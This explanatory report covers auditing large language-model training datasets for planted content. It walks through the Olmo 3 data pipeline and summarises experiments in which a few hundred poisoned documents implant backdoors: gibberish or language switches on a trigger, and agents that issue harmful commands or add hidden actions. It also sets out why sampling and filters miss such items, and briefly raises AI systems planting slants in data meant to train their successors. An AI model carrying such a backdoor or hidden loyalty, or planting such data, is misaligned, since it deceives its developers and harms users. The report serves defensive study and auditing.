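# Auditing large AI training datasets for planted malicious content

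## How training datasets are made, and what planted content is

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developer feeds it a very large body of text, and the program repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which developers count training text) and adjusts itself toward the right answer. The systems behind chatbots and coding agents all start this way. Developers cannot read all of this text, and strangers produced most of it, so someone who wants to change what a model does can try to get suitable text into its training set. Security researchers call this attack data poisoning. A dataset audit checks the data, its records and how people handled it to find such material or rule it out.

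Training has two main phases. In pretraining the model learns from trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, and comes out able to continue almost any text but not much use as an assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour with far smaller sets of example answers, ratings and practice tasks. Most leading companies publish little about the data in either phase. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes nearly all of it, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented one family of models from the first web page to the last practice task. Their largest model has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is small by current standards, but the steps are the usual ones. For its reasoning version the counts are:

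| Stage | Who or what does the work | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawl and text extraction | Common Crawl's crawler, then an extraction program | 252.6 billion documents |
| Rule-based filtering | Hand-written rules and a language detector | 38.8 billion documents |
| Deduplication | Matching programs | 9.7 billion documents |
| Mixing with papers, code and other sources | Scoring programs and small trial models | 3.87 billion documents, 5.93 trillion tokens |
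| Midtraining, a late and more selective stretch of training | Mostly text-generating models | 100 billion tokens |
| Training on long documents | A PDF crawler and a text-generating model | 100 billion tokens |
| Example answers | Models answering collected prompts | 2.25 million examples |
| Preference pairs | A strong model and a weak one | 200,000 prompts |
| Reinforcement learning, practice with automatic scoring | Checking programs and a judge model | about 105,000 prompts |

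### From the web to a pretraining mix

The web pages come from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies large parts of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling across 40.2 million hosts, including 0.7 billion addresses that had not appeared in any earlier crawl. Ettinger and colleagues used 104 such crawls, up to the end of 2024. Nobody controls all of this material. According to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026), site owners decide what a page carries and whether strangers may comment on it, the crawl's operator decides which pages to fetch, and the model's developer decides what to keep.

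Next, a program extracts the readable text from each page's code and discards menus and layout. Every later check runs on this extracted text. *AICC* (2025) compared a conventional extraction program with one built on a language model, using the same crawled pages and identical filters. After filtering, 317 billion tokens remained from the conventional program and 372 billion from the model-based one. An auditor who visits the live page may read text that the model was never trained on, or miss text that it was.

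Next, programs called filters automatically accept or reject each document. Olmo's rules remove 84.6% of the collection by dropping pages that come from blocklisted spam and adult sites, are very short or very long, are full of symbols or repetition, contain stock spam phrases, or aren't in English. These rules target junk, so a fluent, well-formatted page with a false claim in it breaks none of them. Some developers add a classifier for sensitive content, as in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which covers a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens, but such a classifier responds to a page's subject matter and can't identify why somebody wrote it.

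Deduplication removes copies. To find exact copies, the program computes a hash of each document, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical files and changes if the file changes, and keeps one document per hash. This step alone removed 67% of what remained. A looser comparison then caught pages that differ only in a header or footer, and a last pass cut long passages that recur across documents, leaving at least one copy of each. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a case of accidental repetition, a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl and was found only by exact string matching. Hashes are also useful in audits. If someone recorded a file's hash on the day it arrived, an auditor can later confirm that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was clean when it arrived.

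A small classifier scores each surviving page for quality. Its makers trained it with question-and-answer text and chatbot conversations as examples of good writing and ordinary web pages as examples of bad writing, so "quality" means something like resemblance to a helpful explanation. They then sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, trained many tiny models on different blends to predict which would work best, and used the predictions to choose the final mix. By tokens, the mix is 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% program code and 0.04% Wikipedia. The best web pages may appear up to seven times and the worst not at all, so a planted document in the pool may be repeated up to seven times in training or left out.

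Graf and colleagues estimated how much hostile text posted as reader comments would get through this pipeline. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages, replaced comments with their own text in stored copies rather than on live sites, and ran the copies through Olmo's tools. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the insertions, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. At these rates, inserted text would get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages. This is probably an overestimate, because it treats every page with comments as open to posting. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in the pool from which Olmo's developers drew their mix. Pages with natural comments passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, which Graf and colleagues do not consider significantly different from 5.5%. This suggests that the filters discard most pages with comments, at similar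 rates whether or not the comments are hostile.

Larger developers run the same kind of process on more material. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes 20 trillion tokens in 19 categories, and its newest batch of code from the hosting site GitHub alone comes to 173 billion tokens. Smaller developers often skip most of this work and build on datasets that others have published. *OPEN-1B* (2026) took about 450 billion tokens from existing collections, relied on the original publishers' filters, and did no deduplication of its own. Almost all the code in the mix for *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) comes from NVIDIA's datasets. A planted item in one popular collection can therefore reach many models whose developers had no chance to reject it when it was first collected. Those developers have to rely on provenance, the record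 of where a piece of data came from and what people have done to it since.

Two developers can truthfully name the same dataset as their training data and still have trained on different text. *SwaFlow* (2026) used the same published mix as Olmo but counted 6.35 trillion tokens in it instead of 5.93 trillion, because its software splits words into pieces differently. It also kept the repeated passages that the published files only mark for removal, which affects 14.3% of documents.

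### Text that models write, and post-training

Later in the process, models produce a growing share of the data. About 57% of the tokens in Olmo's midtraining mix are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote or rewrote them. For instance, one of OpenAI's smaller models turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. NVIDIA does this at a much larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports 2.1 trillion new tokens that a model made by rephrasing web text. Rewriting gives some protection against planted content, but it works better on some kinds than others. When Graf and colleagues put insertions through a rewriting step, the unnatural strings lost their signal, while about two-thirds of the planted claims of opinion kept their meaning.

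Post-training data is much smaller than pretraining data. According to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), Olmo 3 has 45 billion tokens of it, less than 1% of its pretraining data, and SmolLM3, another open model, has 37.5 billion. The first stage uses example answers. Ettinger and colleagues collected prompts from open datasets, some of them logs of real people talking to chatbots, and had two Chinese reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, write most of the answers. The next stage uses preference data, which consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one labelled better. Many developers pay people to choose the better answer, usually contractors recruited by a vendor. Olmo's developers instead labelled a strong model's answer "better" and a weak model's answer "worse". In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts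 tasks and programs score the results by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. For open-ended conversation, another model gives the score.

The people whose honesty matters therefore change from stage to stage. At first they are millions of web authors, who each contribute a tiny share of the data. In the last stages they may be a few hundred raters, or the company that built the model that wrote the answers.

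### What counts as planted

Planted content is data that someone added to a training set, without the developer's knowledge, to change what the model does. It counts as planted even if it has no effect on the model, and an auditor who reads the data before training cannot know whether it will have one.

Most problems in training data lack at least one defining feature of planted content. Some are unintentional errors. When training of Nemotron 3 Nano was already under way, NVIDIA noticed that its quality classifiers had been giving high scores to translated advertisements and small talk, and a further pass removed about 10.6% of the tokens from the version it published. Careless work, such as a contractor pasting in the same answer all afternoon, also does harm unintentionally. Bias can be unplanned too. Olmo's developers filtered out example answers whose reasoning reflected Chinese political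 values, presumably a legacy of the models that wrote them, and nothing suggests that anyone had put those values there to reach Olmo. Illegal or private material, such as a leaked bank statement, doesn't belong in a training set, but the person who leaked the statement was not trying to influence a model. Conversely, planted content can be legal and even true, such as a thousand accurate but one-sided product reviews.

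Olmo's example answers also include 290 prompts about the model's own identity. Somebody wrote these to change what the model does, so intent and effect are both present. But they are ordinary training data because the developer added them and lists them publicly.

Suppose a site owner, angry at AI companies, fills hidden pages with nonsense to spoil crawlers' data and announces it on the front page. The intent and the desired effect are clear, but it is less clear whether the content is concealed, because a developer who collects billions of pages by machine will not read the announcement. Since the danger comes from the developer's ignorance, "concealed" must mean that the developer does not know about the content, whatever the planter says elsewhere. The nonsense is therefore planted content if it enters the training set unnoticed, but a bad choice of data if the developer reads the notice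 and keeps the pages anyway. The announcement also gives an auditor something to search for.

A bored rater might click at random on pairs of answers and collect the pay. The rater hides this, and the clicks make the model slightly worse. But this is careless work rather than planted content, because the rater wants to finish the shift and doesn't care how the model behaves. A rater who wanted to damage the model in a general way might also click at random, and the two raters' data would look the same. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the data, such as messages or payments.

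### Who would plant what

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank attackers' possible aims by sophistication. The crudest is sabotage, which makes a model less capable and which performance tests should catch fairly easily. An attacker may instead bias the model's opinions, for example toward a government or a company. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the least worrying way to make a model serve an attacker, because standard evaluations can reveal a consistent bias. That seems right for well-known controversies, but less so for subjects that no evaluator thought to include.

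A backdoor is harder to find. It is a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, the model might write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain phrase. The most extreme case is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. Banerjee and Aarne describe a model that needs no trigger and looks for opportunities to do this in any situation. They judged that current models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. A narrow loyalty that appears only in certain situations requires much less capability.

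Banerjee and Aarne sort the likely attackers into states, insiders, terrorist organisations and AI agents with aims of their own. For an audit, an attacker's position in the data pipeline matters more than their type, because it determines which data they can reach. An outsider can only publish text that a crawler might collect. Graf and colleagues assume an outsider who does not know which pages a crawler will visit and has no access to the developer's systems. Any one page is unlikely to get into the dataset, but the outsider can publish many, and experiments suggest that a few hundred successes may be enough. A contractor can reach only a handful of post-training items, but these go almost directly into a small and influential dataset. A vendor supplies whole batches, often with the quality report on them. An employee with the right access can alter files after the checks have run, or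 alter the checks themselves.

AI systems belong on the list because they now do so much of the work of making datasets. For Olmo, models wrote answers, composed tests for code and scored conversations. The criterion of intent is awkward to apply to them. A model would be planting content if it wrote a slant into text because that text would train its successor, but only passing on a bias if the slant was its own, and the text could look alike in both cases.

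### Why an adversary is harder to audit for than noise

Suppose a developer has 200,000 ratings and 2,000 of them are wrong. Mistakes by tired raters are spread across every subject with no consistent bias, so they make the model a little worse at everything. But if a group of raters entered the wrong ratings on purpose, all 2,000 can be about one bank, and they may be the only ratings about that bank in the dataset. In either case, an auditor who rechecks 1,000 ratings at random should expect to find about ten wrong ones and would report the same 1% error rate.

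Errors sometimes cluster, as the menu of month names and NVIDIA's advertisements did. A cluster that nobody is trying to hide is usually easy to find once somebody counts the right thing, and it doesn't change in response to the check. An attacker, however, can change planted items to avoid detection. Olmo's developers published their filtering tools, as open science requires, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who runs such tools on a text and releases it only if it passes.

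This affects how far one can trust the two rates that describe a filter's performance. The true-positive rate is the share of planted items that the filter catches. A developer can measure it only on examples already in hand, so a filter that catches 99% of last year's examples may still miss many items that somebody has since tuned to get past it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter wrongly flags, and it limits how strict the filter can be. At a rate of 0.1%, a filter would flag nearly 3.9 million harmless documents in Olmo's final mix, and any planted documents it caught would be mixed in with them.

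A model audit examines the trained model instead of its training data, either by questioning the model or by studying its internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne recommend model audits alongside data audits. They suit sabotage and a broad slant, which show up in ordinary use. A model with a backdoor, however, seems normal to a tester who never hits on the trigger. The text that taught the model its trigger is usually in the training set, but an auditor would have to find it.

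## How much planted data it takes to change a model

Planted content can be measured by count, the number of planted items, or by share, the fraction of the dataset they make up. If an attack works only when the attacker supplies 0.1% of the tokens, attacking Olmo's pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens would take 5.9 billion planted tokens, or about 3.5 million documents of 1,700 tokens each. Doubling the dataset would double the attacker's work. But if 250 documents are enough, whatever else the dataset contains, a bigger dataset gives no protection. It even helps the attacker, because the developer has to collect text from more sources, and the 250 documents might get in through any of them.

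Earlier pretraining experiments generally kept planted documents at a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, so they could not show whether that share or the number of planted documents matters. A team from the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute designed experiments to separate the two.

### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The datasets normally had about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a computing budget well, so the largest had 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller model sizes, the team also halved and doubled the data, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They scattered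 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each dataset. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, dataset size and number of planted documents three times with different random seeds, the starting values that determine the chance elements of training.

The crude backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it in a pretrained model without post-training. They used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is. If a model gives the T tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_T, the perplexity is exp(−(1/T) · Σ ln pₜ). A value of 50 corresponds to guessing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. They had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted a rise of more than 50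 as a successful attack, because the text is noticeably degraded by then.

With 250 planted documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. This 22-fold drop in the planted documents' share of the data did not weaken the attack. Charts in Anthropic's summary of the work show that the smallest model was the last to respond to 250 documents and had the smallest final rise, about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

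Over a fourfold range, diluting the planted documents with clean text had little effect by itself. The 600-million-parameter model began to produce gibberish after roughly the same number of planted documents whether the amount of clean text was halved, unchanged or doubled. Larger models learn more from each example, which could offset dilution when model size and data grow together, but model size was fixed in these runs. A plausible reason dilution mattered so little is that the trigger appears nowhere else in the data, so adding clean text doesn't contradict what the model learns about it from the planted documents.

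Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour, a switch from English to German, by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the planted share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of planted items the model had seen. The only feature of the mixture that made a clear difference was the density of planted items within a batch, the group of examples the model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. When planted items made up as much as half of a batch, the attack needed more of them. The team suspects that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments, and a batch packed with planted items produces only one. They expect real attacks to use much lower densities, so this effect offers developers little protection.

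### Smaller datasets

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The planted examples taught Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. When Souly and colleagues increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000, the number of planted examples required changed little. They fitted the success rate as 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k), where n is the total number of examples and k is the number planted. As k grows, the exponent shrinks toward zero and the size of the dataset stops mattering. By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 planted examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one summarizes their runs but is a poor guide to much larger ones.

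It took between 50 and 90 planted examples to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages more than 80% of the time, across a hundredfold range of dataset sizes. But the number depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and rose from 20 examples at the highest rate tested to 90 at the lowest. A developer who lowers the learning rate for unrelated reasons may therefore change how much planted data it takes, so an auditor cannot treat any of these figures as a safe limit.

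### More complex behaviours

Producing gibberish and switching languages are simple behaviours to learn. Anthropic said it was unclear whether its result would hold for more complex behaviours, and experiments from 2026 suggest that these take considerably more planted data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and then turned each into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. They planted documents only in the pretraining data, meant to make the agent issue a harmful command when a trigger was present. With 250 planted documents, agents of all three sizes never issued the command. With 2,500, the highest success rate was 1.4% of test prompts, even though one success in 32 attempts at a prompt was enough. When planted documents made up 0.1% of the pretraining data,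 or roughly half a million documents, the largest model reached 92.7% with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger and 10.5% with a rare string of symbols.

Some of the gap between 250 documents and half a million comes from document length. Souly and colleagues planted documents averaging 1,680 tokens, while those of Hu and colleagues averaged about 200, so 250 of the former contain roughly as many tokens as 2,500 of the latter. The gap between 2,500 documents and half a million is still large, although Hu and colleagues set a harder test by measuring the behaviour after post-training.

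Hu and colleagues' results do not show whether the count or the share of planted documents governs this behaviour. In three runs with 50,000 planted documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Larger models had proportionally larger datasets, so the share fell as model size increased while the count stayed the same. Neither measure predicts a success rate that rises and then falls. The pattern may be mostly chance, because each figure comes from a single run, and when they repeated a run of the middle model at a 0.1% share, the results ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

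*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuning study, separates the two measures better. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to add a hidden, harmful action to its work once the date reached a certain year. They varied the numbers of planted and clean examples independently over 161 runs. The agent never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 planted examples, even when those made up nearly half of the dataset, but it commonly did from about 1,000. The result again depended on the number of planted examples rather than their share of the dataset, though it took more than ten times as many as Souly and colleagues had found for simpler behaviours. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which is a much weaker test of dilution than a hundredfold increase.

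Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs on identical data produced backdoors with success rates from 23% to 99.7%. Their training loss, the error that developers watch during training, ended almost the same, so a developer could not have seen the problem in the loss curve. Clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors fired on at most 2% of ordinary prompts. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did, and ordinary testing would probably expose the rest.

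### Opinions and general damage

A planted opinion needs no trigger, and its effect is a matter of degree. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data with planted claims that one company was better than a rival, for instance Boeing than Airbus. They then measured how often each model favoured that company on 20 new pairs of statements. The planted share was 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1%, and the effect generally rose with it. But they gave larger models proportionally more data, so the same share meant many more planted tokens for a larger model. Multiplying share by dataset size gives the approximate counts, which sort the results rather well:

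| Planted tokens | Model size (parameters) | Planted share | Shift toward the favoured company, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

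Models trained on similar numbers of planted tokens mostly shifted by similar amounts, even when those tokens' share of the training data differed tenfold. Model size also varies between rows, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied one thing at a time. It suggests that the number of planted tokens matters for other effects as well as backdoors.

In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured the damage from crude sabotage. They corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and found that the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, was approximately C · ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the runs. A simple argument predicts a = 2. If the model's parameters shift in proportion to ε, and clean training had brought them to a smooth minimum of the error, a small shift raises the error in proportion to the square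 of the shift, so half the corruption does a quarter of the damage. The measured exponent was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest that this is because much of what a model learns comes from rare examples, which makes the dependence on ε less smooth than the argument assumes. Either way, a fixed amount of corruption does less general harm as the dataset grows. A developer who knows that a little junk does little general harm might wrongly conclude that a little planted data is harmless too.

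### Larger models

The 13-billion-parameter model that Souly and colleagues tested is small by current standards. Olmo's largest model has 32 billion parameters, and its pretraining mix has about 185 tokens per parameter rather than 20. In that mix, 420,000 planted tokens would be about 0.000007% of the data, less than a twentieth of the lowest share at which their attack succeeded. Graf and colleagues and Hu and colleagues used even smaller models in their pretraining experiments, so their results don't extend the range. None of these experiments found a model size at which the number of planted documents needed starts to rise, but the figure of 250 was measured only on models of up to 13 billion parameters, so applying it to larger ones is a guess.

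Fine-tuning experiments have used larger models, and they mostly suggest that larger models are easier to change. In one test in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), planted examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a model with 3 billion parameters as in one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, note that another test in that paper found the 11-billion-parameter model less susceptible than the smaller ones. They therefore fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster, although the Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, and the evidence for backdoors was only suggestive. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a share of 1% was always 50 planted examples, and the study can't separate the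 effect of the number of planted examples from the effect of their share.

Hu and colleagues isolated the effect of model size more clearly, because in their main runs all three sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same planted documents. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% as the models grew. If larger models need fewer examples, a developer does not reduce the risk by scaling up the model and the dataset together.

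### What later clean training removes

Most planted web text would enter during pretraining, and the model would then go through a good deal of clean training before anyone used it. Souly and colleagues found that clean training slowly weakens a backdoor. When they continued Pythia's pretraining on clean data alone, the rate at which the model switched to German fell roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so each further drop took longer than the last. The model also soon stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger, so an auditor who tries near misses would be less likely to set off a backdoor after clean training than before it.

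Targeted post-training worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English sharply reduced the backdoor, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. These examples corrected exactly the behaviour that the planted data had taught, so a developer who does not know what that behaviour is cannot write them on purpose. Ordinary safety training may still happen to cover some harmful behaviours.

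The effects of general post-training have varied widely between experiments. After clean instruction tuning, the stage that uses example answers, the smallest model tested by Graf and colleagues kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The backdoor tested by Hu and colleagues survived all of post-training and worked more often after the first stage than before it. With the file-path trigger, the average success rate in the 4-billion-parameter models rose from 30% after pretraining, with one run as low as 1.3%, to 92% after the first stage of post-training. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the conversation format in which the agent receives its tasks. Testing the model before post-training could therefore have missed the backdoor. These figures again count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. In single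 attempts, the backdoor worked about half the time after post-training.

The two results may differ because clean example answers train the same behavior that a planted opinion affects, but never contain a backdoor's trigger. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Until someone does, an auditor should not assume that post-training will remove the effects of planted data that got into pretraining.

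### Few visible items, or many invisible ones

The planted documents in the 250-document experiment were easy to recognise because each one broke off into random tokens. Less obvious text can also work. The documents in the more successful runs of Hu and colleagues read like ordinary technical writing, though a careful reader could still have found the harmful command in them. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) studied planted data with no readable sign of its purpose and found that its share of the training data, rather than the number of planted examples, decided whether it worked.

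The effect of diluting a doubtful dataset with clean material depends on the kind of material. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that in fine-tuning runs with a fixed number of planted examples, adding clean examples of the same kind could make the planted trait stronger. When the clean part was general instruction data, the model almost never showed the trait.

An auditor needs to ask different questions about the two kinds of planting. A handful of overt items may be enough to change a model, so a quality standard stated as a percentage can be far too loose. A rule that allows 0.1% of items to be bad would accept 2,250 bad items among Olmo's 2.25 million example answers. That is more than twice the number at which the backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues commonly took hold, and at least 25 times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages. The auditor therefore has to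 look for individual items, though these do contain something recognisable.

Covert material may have to make up a large part of the dataset to change a model, and reading it may reveal nothing, so it is more useful to ask who could have supplied that much. An outsider who posts on websites would struggle to provide even 1% of a pretraining mix of several trillion tokens. In post-training, a single vendor or text-generating model can supply a large share, as a model did with Olmo's example answers.

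## What reading and random sampling can and cannot find

An auditor who wants to rule out a few hundred planted documents could start by reading the data. There is a simple argument that this cannot work for a large dataset, and that no person can therefore vouch for one. To vouch for a dataset here means to have good grounds, say 95% confidence, for stating that it contains too few planted items to change a model. The argument has four premises:

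1. Nobody can read the whole dataset.
2. Any random sample that people have time to read will probably contain no planted items.
3. Readers may not recognise a planted item when they see one.
4. A filter can narrow the search, but it flags far more harmless items than planted ones.

The calculations below are for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, made up of 10 billion documents of about 1,500 tokens each, in which someone has planted 250 documents. The document length is close to Olmo's average, and the corpus size is between those of the Olmo and Nemotron 3 Ultra datasets. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a simple backdoor in their experiment.

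### Reading everything

An adult reads about 250 words a minute, and a token is about three-quarters of an English word. In a working year of 2,000 hours, one person could read 30 million words, or 40 million tokens. Reading the whole corpus would take 375,000 person-years. At $15 an hour, the wages would be about $11 billion.

Even a developer with that much money would have to trust 375,000 readers, any of whom might miss a planted document or deliberately let one through. Each would see fewer than 27,000 of the 10 billion documents, so they might all miss a slant spread thinly over the corpus. The assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute is also optimistic, because checking a text's facts or working out what a piece of code does takes much longer than following a text.

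Pretraining data is too large for people to read in full, but they could read all of some post-training datasets, including some of those where a single contractor or vendor has the most influence. At five minutes each, Olmo's 200,000 preference prompts and 105,000 practice tasks would take less than 13 person-years to read, which a large company could easily afford. Reading all 45 billion tokens of Olmo's post-training data would take about 1,100 person-years. That is expensive, but a developer could have people read just the batches it trusts least.

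### Drawing a random sample

Suppose k of the D documents in a dataset are planted. A random document is not planted with probability 1 − k/D, so a random sample of n documents misses every planted one with a probability of about (1 − k/D)^n, which is very close to exp(−nk/D) when k/D is small. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one planted document, the auditor needs exp(−nk/D) = 0.05. This gives nk/D = ln 20, or about 3, so the auditor must sample about 3D/k documents.

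If a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 250 planted ones, an auditor needs to randomly sample 1.2% of it, or 120 million documents, for a 95% chance of including at least one planted document. Reading them would take 4,500 person-years. One reader would need four and a half months to read a more realistic sample of 10,000 documents, which would have a 1-in-4,000 chance of including a planted one.

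The result depends heavily on how many items an attack needs:

| Dataset | Planted items | Where the number comes from | Sample for a 95% chance of drawing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion documents | 250 | Gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues | 120 million |
| 10 billion documents | 500,000 | Harmful-command backdoor of Hu and colleagues, taken as a count | 60,000 |
| 10 billion documents | 10 million | The same backdoor, taken as a share of 0.1% | 3,000 |
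| 2.25 million example answers | 90 | Language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, highest count | 74,000 |
| 2.25 million example answers | 1,000 | Hidden-action backdoor of Pallakonda and colleagues | 6,700 |

If an attack needs a fixed share of the data, the same sample size works for a dataset of any size, and 3,000 documents are enough to catch a share of 0.1%. If it needs a fixed count of documents, the sample has to grow in proportion to the dataset, so large datasets are both easy to attack and hard to sample. It is unclear which applies to the backdoor of Hu and colleagues, and the auditor's work differs twentyfold between the two cases.

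By the same formula, an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a sample of n documents can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 3D/n documents in the dataset are planted. For a clean sample of 10,000 from the 10-billion-document corpus, that limit is 3 million documents, 12,000 times as many as the simple backdoor needed.

A successful search would also leave most of the planted material in the corpus, because the 1.2% sample would contain only three of the 250 documents on average. But every planted document in the experiment by Souly and colleagues contained the same trigger phrase, so an auditor who noticed the phrase in one document could search the corpus for it and find the rest in hours. Planted opinions need not share any phrase, so finding one would help much less. Removing one attacker's documents also wouldn't rule out a second attacker.

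### Recognising a planted item

These figures assume that a reader recognises every planted document they see. If the reader recognises only a fraction r of them, the chance of missing them all rises to exp(−nkr/D), and the auditor needs to read 1/r times as many documents. At r = 0.5, the required sample grows from 120 million documents to 240 million. For planted data with no readable sign of its purpose, like the data Draganov and colleagues studied, r is close to zero and no sample is large enough.

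Few studies have measured r. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) comes close in its study of Poison Fountain, a source that openly describes its output as poisoned training data. Three researchers read a random sample of 322 of the source's 1,971 usable documents, looking for nonexistent programming functions, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic. By majority vote, they found at least one such defect in 219 documents, or 68%. They agreed very closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

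Sampling works very well on material like this, since a random sample of three documents has a 97% chance of including a defective one. But the researchers knew where the documents came from and what kinds of defect to look for, and they still found nothing wrong with 103 of the 322, though some of those may have been free of errors. A reader who came across the same documents among ordinary web pages, with four or five minutes for each, would presumably find defects in fewer than 68% of them. AI models also miss errors. One of Google's models found only 50% to 60% of the errors that Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, had planted in academic papers, even when it was given seven or fewer papers at a time.

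An auditor can estimate r, the share of malicious documents that readers catch, by mixing known examples into the documents they read and counting how many they report. Banerjee and Aarne recommend testing filters this way, mainly to detect whether someone has tampered with them. The estimate holds only for the kinds of document the auditor thought to plant.

### Filtering first

A filter can examine every document, so an auditor could read only what it flags. On the 10-billion-document corpus, a filter with a true-positive rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag about 248 of the 250 planted documents and about 10 million harmless ones. About one flagged document in 40,000 would be planted. Reading all the flagged documents would take 375 person-years, a thousandth of the time needed for the full corpus but still too long for most developers.

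The cause is the base rate, the share of planted documents before any filtering. Here it is 250 in 10 billion, or one in 40 million. The false-positive rate would also have to be about one in 40 million for even half of the flagged documents to be planted. Improving the true-positive rate from 99% to 100% would flag two or three more planted documents, but the 10 million harmless ones would still be flagged.

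Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much planted text an attacker would have to submit to get enough of it past a very good filter. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, must survive. If the filter catches 99.9% of planted text, the attacker has to submit a thousand times that amount, or 287 million tokens. If it catches 99%, 29 million tokens are enough. These amounts are 0.00029% and 0.000029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens, their estimate for a model with 5 trillion parameters. They conclude that even extremely accurate filters let through enough planted text to compromise a model.

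Their arithmetic is right, but they use the wrong document length. Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens, which raises the two totals to 420 million and 42 million. The lower figure may come from Souly and colleagues' description of how they built each document, from up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text and 400 to 900 random tokens. The midpoints, 500 and 650, add up to 1,150 if characters are wrongly counted as tokens. The correction hardly matters to the argument because the number of documents stays the same, at 250,000 for the better filter and 25,000 for the other.

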